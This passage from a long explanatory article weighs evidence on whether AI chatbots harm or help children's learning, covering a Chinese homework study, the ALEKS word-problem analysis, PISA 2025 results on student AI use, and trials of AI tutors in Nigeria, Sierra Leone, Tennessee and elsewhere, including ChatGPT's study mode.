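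A harder problem is that students chose whether to use AI, and those who did might already have been losing interest in school. However, their earlier scores had followed almost the same path as non-users' scores, with an average gap of only about 0.2%. This makes a gradual decline an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a sudden disruption. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, gives an example in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents leave their children behind to work elsewhere, and those children's results drop sharply. If some of them turned to AI when a parent left, a drop caused by the parent's absence would look like an effect of AI.

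Strömberg and colleagues answer that such shocks should also have hit students who didn't use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when almost no one used it. Yet only five non-users in the sample had their average score fall by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the full explanation and thinks they probably played a very minor part.

He also points to the size of the result. The monthly average fell by 20%, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is extraordinary in education research. By comparison, a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. The figure is so large partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks across seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out good and bad results and leaves students closer together, so the same drop in marks counts as more standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was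 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is still larger than the usual gain from retrieval practice.

The time saved also does not easily explain the lost marks. AI saved students 2.2 to 2.8 of the 42 to 44 hours a week they spent in class and on their main homework. This 5% or 6% cut in study time was associated with a 20% fall in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework is a form of practice testing, which teaches more per hour than most kinds of study. They add that students who skip it may learn less from the next lesson, and probably use AI for smaller tasks during the week too. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure any of them.

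The data cannot establish whether the result would hold outside this county. The researchers consider it typical of Chinese counties away from the rich coast. But its students sit in classes of 50 to 60 and do seven to nine hours of main homework a week, so homework may carry more of the teaching there than in many other countries. If so, copying it would reduce learning more. The finding that AI users learned less is considerably more reliable than the 20% figure, which may be too high even for this county and should not be applied to children elsewhere.

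### Word problems and graphing problems

Another way to look for harm is to compare schoolwork that a chatbot can easily do with schoolwork that it can't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ALEKS, a maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The study did not rely on students to be honest about using AI, which is an advantage because in a separate study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and others, more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it.

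ALEKS includes word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, and graphing problems, in which the student must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Until late 2022, the time students spent on the two types changed in roughly similar ways. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less and less time on word problems, while the time on graphing problems stayed about the same. By the third quarter of 2025, high-school students' time on word problems had fallen by 31% relative to graphing problems, and college students' time by 27%.

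Faster answers alone don't show harm, since students might have got better at word problems. The researchers checked this using a placement test that ALEKS runs for more than 400 American colleges to decide where new students start in maths. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others at home. Students at home had started to answer word problems faster, but supervised students took as long as ever, so the extra speed at home probably came from outside help.

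Answers in supervised tests also got worse. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graphing problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%.

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* overstates the preprint's main estimate, a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. It equates this with a fall in correct answers from about 80% to about 60%. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% makes them 3 to 1, which is 75% right, a loss of about 5 points rather than 20. A fall to 60% would leave odds of 1.5 to 1, a reduction of more than 60%. The mistake probably arose because 20 points is a quarter of 80.

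The contrast between the two types of problem rules out many other explanations. School closures during the pandemic, weaker teaching or distraction by phones would probably have hurt graphing as well. A change in which students took the test should also have affected both types. The difference between supervised and unsupervised tests is evidence against a general decline in maths, which would not make students do better at home.

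Weaker reading skills could also explain part of the pattern. Word problems require more reading than graphing problems, so if new college students had become weaker readers, their supervised results would have fallen on word problems alone. Cheating could have raised the unsupervised results at the same time. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that they know of no other explanation that fits the whole pattern, but these two causes together could explain much of it. However, the gap between the two types of problem did not start to widen until ChatGPT appeared, and a slow decline in reading would probably have widened it earlier.

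The evidence on learning is also much thinner than it looks from the headline numbers. The researchers had 3.2 million records of practice, but the supervised result rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions. They used only questions that ALEKS had assigned at random, because it normally picks questions to suit the student, which would have distorted the comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The student who starts at 80% would end up anywhere from just under 80% to about 69%. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graphing problem" 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce an effect as large. It did in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

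The researchers also could not tell whether a particular student had used AI. The practice records and the placement tests came from different groups of students, so they could not check whether a student who copied answers in practice later failed similar questions on the test. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. It is hard to say whether the result helps or hurts the company. It supports the company's case for problems that chatbots can't easily do, but it also means that ALEKS may be crediting students with knowledge they don't have.

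Rismanchian told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that he worries the same thing may be happening in writing and science. The large losses in politics and geography in the Chinese county give him some reason to worry.

Most of those who took the supervised tests were about to enter college, so their results are weak evidence about younger children. The practice records cover younger children but contain only the time spent on each problem. Middle-school students spent 9% less time on word problems relative to graphing problems, and fifth graders' time did not detectably change. Rismanchian and colleagues think this is because younger children do less of their work alone and have less freedom to use AI. That would protect them only while adults are watching, and in the Chinese county the younger secondary students lost more.

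## How many children are affected, and which

Most surveys of children and AI measure how many use it for schoolwork, which is a poor guide to how many it harms. A child who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and one who has it write the lab report both count as users, but only the second is taking a shortcut. Even then, the child may not learn noticeably less if the shortcuts are rare or the child already knew the material. So the share of children who use AI should be larger than the share who take shortcuts, which should be larger than the share who learn less. Altman's "some kids" refers to the children who learn less, and nobody has counted them directly.

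### How many use AI for schoolwork

In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026, 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used a chatbot for tasks such as researching an assignment or solving maths problems, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). In 2024, 26% told Pew they used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Use has clearly grown, but it may not have doubled, because the earlier question asked only about ChatGPT.

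British figures look much higher. *Pupils concerned AI is harming ability to learn, research finds* (Adams, 2025) describes a survey for Oxford University Press in which only 2% of 13- to 18-year-olds said they did not use AI for schoolwork, and 80% said they used it regularly. But 32% of 15-year-olds in Scotland said they never or almost never used it, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. Scottish teenagers are unlikely to be that different from other British ones, so the surveys may have reached different kinds of students, or a student who had tried AI twice may have counted as a user in one and a non-user in the other.

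Younger children use chatbots too, though it is less clear how often they use them for school. In March 2026, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media asked children whether they had ever tried one, and 67% of those aged 9 to 17 had, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried*. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported that the share was nearly half among 9- to 12-year-olds and nearly three-quarters by age 13. These figures would include children who had tried a chatbot only once, for something other than school.

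The best figures come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and maths. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs it every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. Unlike most surveys, PISA measures both how often students use AI and how well they do on a test without it.

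On average across OECD countries, 14% of students said they never or almost never used AI chatbots for schoolwork, and about one in five used them almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results. Students also reported what they used AI for. The table gives the shares who used it for each purpose at least once or twice a week:

| Purpose | OECD average | Scotland |
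|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 45.5% | 29.8% |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31.2% | 16.1% |
| Summarising a text they had to read | 29.7% | 15.5% |
| Drafting texts for writing assignments | 28.8% | 12.5% |

In an average OECD class of 30, about four students hardly ever use AI for schoolwork, about six use it almost every day, and about nine have it draft their writing at least once a week.

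Students' use of AI varies widely between countries. Almost 40% of students in Japan said they never or almost never used AI for schoolwork, compared with 4% in Viet Nam. In Viet Nam, 52% had AI draft texts at least weekly, according to *PISA 2025*, a commentary by the OECD's director for education and skills (Schleicher, 2026). The share was above 40% in nine other places, including Singapore, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia.

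There are no comparable figures for India, where Altman was speaking. India last took part in PISA in 2009, when only Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh were represented and it ranked 72nd out of 74, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026). OpenAI's statement that India has more student users of ChatGPT than any other country doesn't show what share of Indian students use it, because India has so many students that it could rank first even if that share were modest.

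### How many take shortcuts

Having AI draft a writing assignment is the closest use to a shortcut in the PISA questionnaire, and 29% of students did it at least weekly. This figure could overestimate shortcut use because it includes students who wrote their own version first and asked for another to compare. It could also be an underestimate, because the questionnaire had no item for copying answers to maths problems and so the figure leaves out students who only did that. Some of them may have ticked "to help me learn", a flattering description that fits almost any use of a chatbot.

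The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, asked American high-school students more directly about shortcuts. Between a quarter and almost half, depending on the task, said they had used AI to avoid work such as solving maths problems or doing assigned reading, according to the education blogger Jacobs. Only 22% said they used AI without the teacher's permission. Perhaps many teachers allow AI without realising what students do with it, or perhaps students find it easier to admit to avoiding work than to breaking a rule.

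Students probably under-report both, as many undergraduates did in the small study mentioned earlier. Children answering an anonymous questionnaire have less reason to lie, but they may not think of what they do as avoiding work. This may partly explain why the Chinese study, which used homework times instead of students' admissions, found a much higher rate. In that study, about four in five longer-term AI users rushed their homework.

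Students in OECD countries are also spending less time on homework. They reported about 1.4 hours a day in 2025, down 11% from 2022 by the OECD's calculation. Students taking shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could teachers setting less homework, perhaps because they no longer trust the work students hand in.

In the Oxford University Press survey, 62% of students said AI had had a negative impact on their skills and development at school, and one in four agreed that it made finding answers too easy. This is a useful corrective to Altman's account of excited students, though the same student could be both excited and worried. It is weak evidence about learning, because students are poor judges of how much they have learned. Oxford University Press also sells textbooks, so it has a financial interest in the answer, as OpenAI does.

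### What PISA found about scores

The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported that students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments scored 509 in science on average, while those who did so every day or almost every day scored 481. The 28-point gap is adjusted for family background. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, so the gap is equivalent to nearly a year and a half.

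The gaps were similar for the other two set tasks, summarising and preliminary research. Across all three, students who did not use AI scored about 20 points higher than those who did, according to the OECD. But among students who used AI for summarising and research, those who used it between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used it almost every day or only once or twice a year. All three groups scored lower than students who didn't use it.

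The pattern was different for students who used AI "to help me learn". After adjustment for family background, those who did so once or twice a week scored about the same as non-users. Daily users and those who used it twice a month or less scored lower. The Star reported that weekly users outperformed everyone, including non-users, but the OECD describes weekly users and non-users as similar.

Students who did not use AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer homes than frequent users did. Since students from richer homes tend to score higher on tests, adjusting for family background should have widened the non-users' lead, whereas it usually shrinks gaps in test scores.

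### Why the gaps do not prove harm

The adjustment covers family background but not how good students were at science before they started using AI. Schleicher points out that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. If so, daily users would have scored lower even if AI had no effect on their learning. The Chinese researchers could check this by comparing each student's scores before and after, but PISA tests each student only once.

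Students who had AI summarise a text only once or twice a year still scored lower than non-users. Such rare use can't have reduced their learning much, so something other than AI must explain most of the difference. It may also explain part of the gap between daily users and non-users.

The size of the gap is also a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when students sat the test. To account for all 28 points, drafting writing assignments with AI every day would have had to roughly halve the amount of science students learned in that time. It is more likely that these students also use AI for many other things, work less hard, or were weaker to begin with.

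The pattern also varies by country. Students who had AI draft their writing at least weekly scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. (The Canadian and New Zealand samples fell short of at least one of PISA's standards.) The large positive differences in Thailand and Macao would be hard to explain if drafting with AI did the same damage everywhere. Stronger students in Thailand may have taken up AI first.

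Students who used AI daily reported more curiosity than those who used it less often, whichever task they used it for, though the comparison with non-users was more mixed. Motivation to learn was generally highest among weekly users. These are self-reports, but they suggest that heavy use isn't only a symptom of boredom.

Some news coverage went further than the results allow. Hong (2026), in the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, begins by saying PISA found that AI had led to a drop in test scores, but later quotes the OECD's warning that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact". PISA scores were falling long before ChatGPT. Between 2018 and 2025, reading scores fell most among the richest quarter of students. This doesn't clearly implicate AI, even though these students use it more, because more than half of that period came before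 ChatGPT's release. Schleicher adds that tests of nine- and ten-year-olds in 2016 and 2021 foreshadowed most of the fall in reading.

PISA could also understate the present danger. Knill (2026), a mathematician at Harvard, thinks that AI's effect has not yet appeared in the scores because the systems of 2025 were much weaker than today's. Better systems can do more of a student's homework, which makes shortcuts more tempting. They can also explain things better and make fewer mistakes, so a child who uses them well may gain more. PISA's scores can't show which effect is larger in 2026.

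### What the evidence can still rule out

Daily users tend to come from wealthier families, so family wealth doesn't explain why they do worse. PISA also doesn't support the idea that children need AI to do well at school. If regular use already gave students a large advantage in science, daily users should have scored higher than other students, unless they had started far behind.

Very large losses are also unlikely. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so a gap of 28 points is about 0.28 standard deviations. In the Chinese county, AI users' monthly maths scores fell by 0.84 standard deviations. If daily users in OECD countries had lost that much in science, they would have had to start more than half a standard deviation ahead of non-users to end up only 28 points behind. But the Chinese losses were much smaller on entrance exams, which, like PISA, test what students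 have learned over many years. A loss of that smaller size could easily be part of the PISA gap.

American test scores are consistent with this. ChatGPT activity drops in the summer, when schools close, and it drops most where students account for much of the use. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) measured these drops in 2023 and 2024, using web traffic and Google searches, to identify the areas where students relied on ChatGPT most. It then compared scores in those areas with scores elsewhere on college entrance exams and dozens of state and national tests. Heavier use made almost no difference to average scores in any subject, or to the scores of the strongest or weakest students.

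This is good evidence that most American high-school students were not learning much less because of ChatGPT by 2024. It is weaker evidence that no students were learning much less, because an average can stay the same while some students lose and others gain, and a comparison between areas would miss harm that was about equally common in all of them. The result is also consistent with the Chinese study, which estimated only a small fall in its county's average up to mid-2024. The difference between two places that both use AI would usually be smaller than that fall.

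### Lessons in judging AI answers

About six in ten students in OECD countries said they had been given tasks in lessons that involved assessing the quality of AI-generated information. About a third of all students said they did this often or very often. The share who had ever done it ranged from 31% in some countries to more than 80% in others.

Students who had such lessons and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than non-users and occasional users. The Star reports that among daily users, those whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI's answers scored 13 points higher. Such lessons might help because a student who looks for mistakes in an answer has to think about the subject and is less likely to copy it.

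However, the OECD found that advantaged students were more likely to get these lessons, so the higher scores may partly reflect their homes and schools. A note in the same chapter supports this. Across all students, those who had assessed AI's answers in class scored no higher on average once the OECD accounted for student and school background. The roughly eight in ten students who had practised judging online information in general did score higher. The general skill may matter more than anything specific to AI, though better schools may also teach it more often.

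Unequal access to the lessons would be a problem even if they had only a small effect. A child from a poor family who uses AI every day is less likely than a richer child to have practised finding its mistakes in school, and may have nobody at home who can point them out. The OECD warns of a new divide between rich and poor students. So far, though, poorer students have been less likely to use AI for schoolwork, so they miss out on whatever help it can give as well as the temptation to take shortcuts.

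### Which children are most at risk

How a child uses AI, and how often, seems to matter more than who the child is. The children at greatest risk are probably those who use it almost daily to write, read or solve problems for them. Beyond that, it is hard to identify a single vulnerable group. In the Chinese county, the strongest students lost the most, although weak students are usually assumed to be most at risk and may well turn to AI more. Teachers can easily overlook a small drop in a good student's marks.

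The evidence has a bigger gap for younger children. PISA covers only 15-year-olds, and the Chinese study included nobody below grade 7. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have tried a chatbot, but no study here shows what regular use does to children that young. They still have more of the basic skills to learn, which is a reason for caution.

A child's country also matters, but heavy AI use in a country doesn't always go with low scores. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI relatively little and score highly in science, while students in Singapore, where the government promotes AI, use it heavily and score even higher. Education systems with more AI use tend to have lower scores, but differences in use account for only 16% of the variation in scores. Many of the countries with the heaviest use are also poorer, and their scores were low before chatbots existed.

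### "Some", "many" or "most"?

"Some" is certainly true, but "many" would have been fairer. About one in five 15-year-olds in OECD countries uses AI for schoolwork almost daily, and nearly three in ten have it draft their writing at least weekly. If only half of the daily users were learning less as a result, that would be one student in ten. The half is a guess, but it doesn't seem too high given how much heavy users lost in the Chinese study.

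The evidence does not support "most" for children in general. Fewer than a third of students in OECD countries use AI weekly for any one of the set tasks, although the share who use it for at least one of them must be higher. Weekly use for learning is not associated with lower science scores, and average American scores had barely changed by 2024. "Most" may be accurate for longer-term users in the Chinese county, where rushed homework was the norm and exam scores fell sharply.

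Altman's more positive view of the majority is no better established. Most students in OECD countries use AI for schoolwork at least occasionally, but fewer than half use it weekly to help them learn, and those who do score about the same as non-users in PISA's science test. They may be achieving more in ways that PISA doesn't test, such as finishing projects they could not have attempted alone. There is little sign of harm to children who ask AI for an explanation once or twice a week. The risk is much greater for those who have it do their reading, writing or problem-solving on most school days. The evidence is thinnest for the many children in between.

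## Evidence that AI can help children learn

Altman's more hopeful claim was that AI helps most students to learn more and do more. Students' work usually improves while they have AI, which supports the claim that they do more, but it is harder to show that they learn more. In a semester-long trial at an American university, students with early access to an AI tutor did better on their maths homework but no better in exams taken without it, according to a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues that Stanford University published in November 2026. However, several trials with children have found gains in learning, usually with an AI tutor and a teacher in the room.

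### How an AI tutor works

An AI tutor often uses the same model as a general-purpose chatbot, with instructions to teach. It asks the student to attempt the problem, gives hints in steps, checks understanding and withholds the finished answer.

Suppose a boy has to add 2/3 and 1/4, and wrongly believes that you add the tops and then the bottoms. If he types the problem into a general-purpose chatbot, it will probably convert both fractions to twelfths and show that 8/12 plus 3/12 is 11/12. He could learn from this if he read it carefully, but he could also just copy down 11/12 and still believe that you add the bottoms.

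An AI tutor first asks for his own answer, 3/7. It then asks whether 3/7 and 2/3 are each more or less than a half. He notices that his total is smaller than one of the numbers he added. The tutor asks what size of piece would fit into both thirds and quarters and, if he is stuck, suggests counting up in threes and in fours until he reaches the same number. He gets to twelve and works out 11/12 himself. The tutor then sets him 1/2 plus 1/5 without any hints. If he answers 2/7, he is still adding the denominators, and the tutor goes back a step.

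The boy spends several minutes with the tutor on a sum that the chatbot could finish in seconds, so a tired or bored student has a reason to prefer the chatbot.

### Four trials in schools

The results of AI tutoring trials depend heavily on what the comparison group did. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot in Nigeria and summarised an earlier trial in Ghana. Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI ran a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reported on two years of AI tutoring in Tennessee.

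| Place | Students with AI | Comparison group | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | English with a chatbot, twice a week after school for six weeks | Ordinary classes only | 0.31 |
| Ghana | Maths with an AI tutor on WhatsApp, an hour a week | No access to the tutor | 0.36 |
| Sierra Leone | Half of maths lessons with Google's Gemini, for eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 |
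| Tennessee | Remedial maths on Khan Academy with an AI tutor, over two years | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

For comparison, Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3. The gain in Tennessee was by far the smallest, and the comparison students there already had small-group lessons and often had practice software too. AI would plausibly add more where the alternative is worse, though the four places differ in many other ways.

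### After school in Nigeria

The World Bank ran the Nigerian programme in June and July 2024 at nine state schools in Benin City. Students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs at a computer, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt from the teacher that instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor. The designers drew on Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties, and some prompts called for retrieval practice. Teachers walked around and kept students on task but did not teach.

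Students took the final test with pencil and paper while monitors watched, so they had no help from AI. The gain of 0.31 slightly overstates the benefit, because the test included questions about AI and computers, which the comparison group had less chance to learn about. The gain was 0.24 on the English questions alone and 0.21 on the school's own English exam. The exam result is more convincing because the school ran the exam independently and it covered much more than the programme did.

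De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year, so even a modest improvement equals a lot of schooling. By the same arithmetic, the gain in English alone would equal 1.1 to 1.6 years. The researchers also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, which would be at least four times the average effect of human tutoring. This projection assumes that every extra session would help as much as the last.

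The most serious objection is that the comparison group got no extra teaching. Students in the programme had up to 18 more hours of English, and the trial can't rule out that an after-school club without AI would have helped them as much. Students who attended more sessions gained more, but the extra time alone could explain that. The best reply is that a good English club needs good English teachers, who are scarce in the region, whereas the teachers in this programme had three days of training and only had to supervise. Comparing the programme with no extra teaching is reasonable for a government deciding whether to fund it, but it doesn't tell a parent whether AI is better than a textbook.

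The final test was also missed by 36% of the students chosen for the programme and half of the comparison group. The estimated gain stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of students had dropped out of each group, but it fell by half, to 0.16, when one large school was excluded. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced every result from the data, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't settle the question about extra time.

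### Ghana, India and Harvard

In the Ghanaian trial, Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested a maths tutor called Rori in eleven schools. Over eight months, students who used it gained about five points on a 35-question test, while the others gained two. Those using Rori had phones for only an hour a week, so they probably took the test without it, though neither De Simone and colleagues nor Oreopoulos and Low say so in their summaries. About a quarter of the students dropped out.

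The trial in India predates ChatGPT, so no student could have used a modern chatbot in the final test. Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) studied an after-school programme for middle-school students, in which software adjusted exercises to each student's level. De Simone and colleagues report that students gained 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. The result is encouraging for personalised practice in India, but it is weak support for Altman, because the software could not hold a conversation or write a student's homework.

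Unusually, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared AI with good teaching in their trial at Harvard. Undergraduates had one physics lesson in a well-designed class, where they worked actively on problems, and another at home with an AI tutor built for the course. The researchers randomised the order. In their summary of the trial, Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, but they don't mention whether students had AI during the test.

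But the test came straight after the lesson, and Roediger and Karpicke's experiment showed how misleading an immediate test can be. Harvard undergraduates are also probably much better than schoolchildren at studying alone. The trial shows that a carefully built tutor can teach a physics lesson very well to students like these, but it can't show that a 13-year-old would learn as much from ChatGPT at home.

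### Replacing lessons in Sierra Leone

In the Sierra Leone trial, the AI sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so the objection about extra time does not apply. The researchers enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8, and randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini. Google set up the accounts so that students could use only Guided Learning, a feature that turns Gemini into a tutor. In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

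An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students used Gemini only in the chosen lessons, so they almost certainly took the final test without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or larger than that of most human tutoring.

Google has an interest in a good result, but the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and Oxford MeasurEd scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. A more serious problem is that, although teachers in both groups had the same training, only the Gemini classes were supposed to follow a new lesson structure. Some of the gain may have come from working in pairs and discussing the topic afterwards. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges that the teachers were essential to the result.

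Students who were already good at maths benefited most. Based on the researchers' estimates, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one equally far below average gained about 0.06. Stronger students also gained more in Nigeria. An AI tutor could therefore raise the average while leaving weaker students further behind, which would not be what Altman meant by bringing every child along.

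Only 5% of the conversations in Sierra Leone were mainly attempts to get an answer, whereas most students with the general-purpose chatbot in the Turkish trial just asked for the answer. The teachers and the locked accounts probably both contributed to this difference, and a child at home may have neither.

A British trial went further and required human tutors to approve every message from the AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 over seven weeks. When a student's answer suggested a misunderstanding, the platform opened a text chat with either a human tutor or the AI. Students who chatted with the AI corrected their mistakes at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor, and did better on later topics. The researchers measured this from answers on the platform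 rather than in a separate exam. The platform also presented the tutor as human in every chat, and students might have made less effort if they had known they were talking to AI.

### When students can ignore the tutor

In a trial at 18 Tennessee middle schools, talking to the AI tutor was mostly optional, and students mostly chose not to do it. The students were behind in maths, and every school already held remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, students spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a free learning site, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click.

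Students improved slightly on the maths test the district gives every student each term. Khanmigo was not part of this test. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations, less than half the average for human tutoring. Khan Academy produces similar gains without AI, so Khanmigo may have added nothing.

This may be because students didn't use Khanmigo much. In the second year, almost every student tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of sessions where they got something wrong. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't use Khanmigo detectably more.

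Oreopoulos and Low point out that the programme cost about $15 per student per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A small gain at that price may be good value. But if practice software produces the same gain without AI, the gain comes from the software rather than the AI. Matthew Kraft, who studies tutoring, told Education Week (2026) that AI can't ensure "high attendance, sustained tutoring over time, and strong relationships". A human tutor can also notice when a child is stuck and too embarrassed to ask for help.

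*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) best isolates the effect of AI itself. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district used the same maths software for one class, but only some had its AI tutor. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake.

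A week later, students took a short test in class, apparently without AI. Among those who had needed three correct answers in a row, students who had practised with AI did about three percentage points better on the first type of problem they had practised, a marginally significant gain. They did no better on the type they hadn't practised. The gain is about as much as could be expected from an hour's practice. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

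### The Stanford review

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education for strong evidence of cause and effect, and found 52 that met their standard. Some of the papers they excluded were also experiments. Of the 868 papers added between the March and November reviews, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies, but only 32 passed the screening. A language model did the first round of screening and may have missed some good papers. Most papers in the collection are preprints, and Google's charitable arm helped fund the work.

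The review found that students generally learned more when AI explained material, guided practice or gave feedback than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. This comparison also relies partly on studies in which students chose how to use AI, such as Contractor and Reyes's trial.

Trials with schoolchildren have had mixed results. Among 58 American high-school students, those who studied neuroscience with an interactive AI platform remembered more after three to seven days than those who used a digital textbook. But when 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages of text, taking notes led to better understanding and memory than using a chatbot alone. The students still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In other trials, Walker and colleagues also found that students enjoyed AI more but learned no more from it.

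It is also unclear which features make an AI tutor work. In the Turkish trial, hints did less harm than answers. But in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In another trial, German students in grades 7 to 9 did no better with a version of ChatGPT that added prompts about learning strategies than with the ordinary version.

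The choice of problems may matter as well. In a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students, everyone had the same AI tutor, but some got practice problems that a model chose to suit their behaviour. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI than students who worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The trial was longer than most, but it compared two ways of using AI, so it can't show that students learned more than they would have without it.

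Most of the evidence still comes from universities, and few trials last longer than a term. The American trials that found lasting gains followed students for at most a week after the lesson. Walker and colleagues found no evidence that settles whether gains persist or whether AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker students.

### ChatGPT's study mode

On 29 July 2025, well before Altman spoke in New Delhi, OpenAI released study mode, which makes ChatGPT behave more like a tutor. It was a response to the use of ChatGPT as a shortcut.

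ChatGPT's study mode, which students turn on by choosing "Study and learn" from a menu, asks about their level and goals, offers hints and guiding questions, breaks explanations into short sections and sets quizzes. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the feature runs on written instructions to the model, which the company developed with teachers and other experts. OpenAI warned that this approach could lead to mistakes and inconsistent behaviour. It designed the feature with college students in mind, although schoolchildren use ChatGPT too.

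Students can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI lists as a key feature under "flexibility". The boy adding fractions could therefore ignore the tutor's question about halves, turn study mode off and copy down 11/12. At launch, OpenAI planned to train the same teaching behaviour into its main models. It was also exploring clearer diagrams, ways to set goals and track progress across conversations, and more personal lessons. These additions might make study mode more attractive, but none would stop a student who just wants the answer.

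Walker and colleagues list one evaluation of study mode, by Kao and colleagues (2025), with 90 tenth-grade students at a Taiwanese high school. Some did science activities with study mode, some got feedback from classmates without AI, and the rest had neither. Students with study mode scored higher than both other groups on argument and critical thinking, and felt more confident. They did not become significantly better at managing their own learning, the skill they would need to keep study mode on at home. In their summary, Walker and colleagues don't say whether the students took the final test without AI. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and because the researchers assigned students to study mode, it can't show how many would choose it.

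A trial at the University of Maryland suggests that few people turn on a guided mode if they have to do it themselves. Researchers gave a chatbot that drew on course materials to some of the courses in the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The chatbot answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to guided tutoring, and only two instructors ended the term with that setting on. Just 0.7% of students' 3,460 requests were for feedback on their own attempt, according to the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*. Final grades were lower in courses with the chatbot, which is hard to explain because only about 15% of students said they had ever used it, and grades also fell among those who hadn't. The blogger suggests that having the chatbot in the course made students feel freer to use AI in general.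 That is possible, but the blog is openly hostile to AI in schools, and the usage figures are more informative than this explanation.

A school can remove the switch, as Google did for the students in Sierra Leone. That should work well during lessons, but a student with a locked school account can still open a different chatbot on a phone. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* quotes Omorogbe Uyiosa, a student in the Nigerian programme who is enthusiastic about AI, as saying that "it can be anything you want it to be", depending on the prompt. A teacher supplied the opening prompt in his lessons, but most children write their own at home.

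## Google, calculators and the skills that still matter

The trials of AI are too short to show what it does to a child over ten years of school. Altman argued from history instead. Spelled out, his comparison with Google runs roughly like this:

1. Teachers feared that Google would undermine education.
2. Schools adapted, and teachers stopped worrying.
3. Students lost little of value, because anyone can look up a date.
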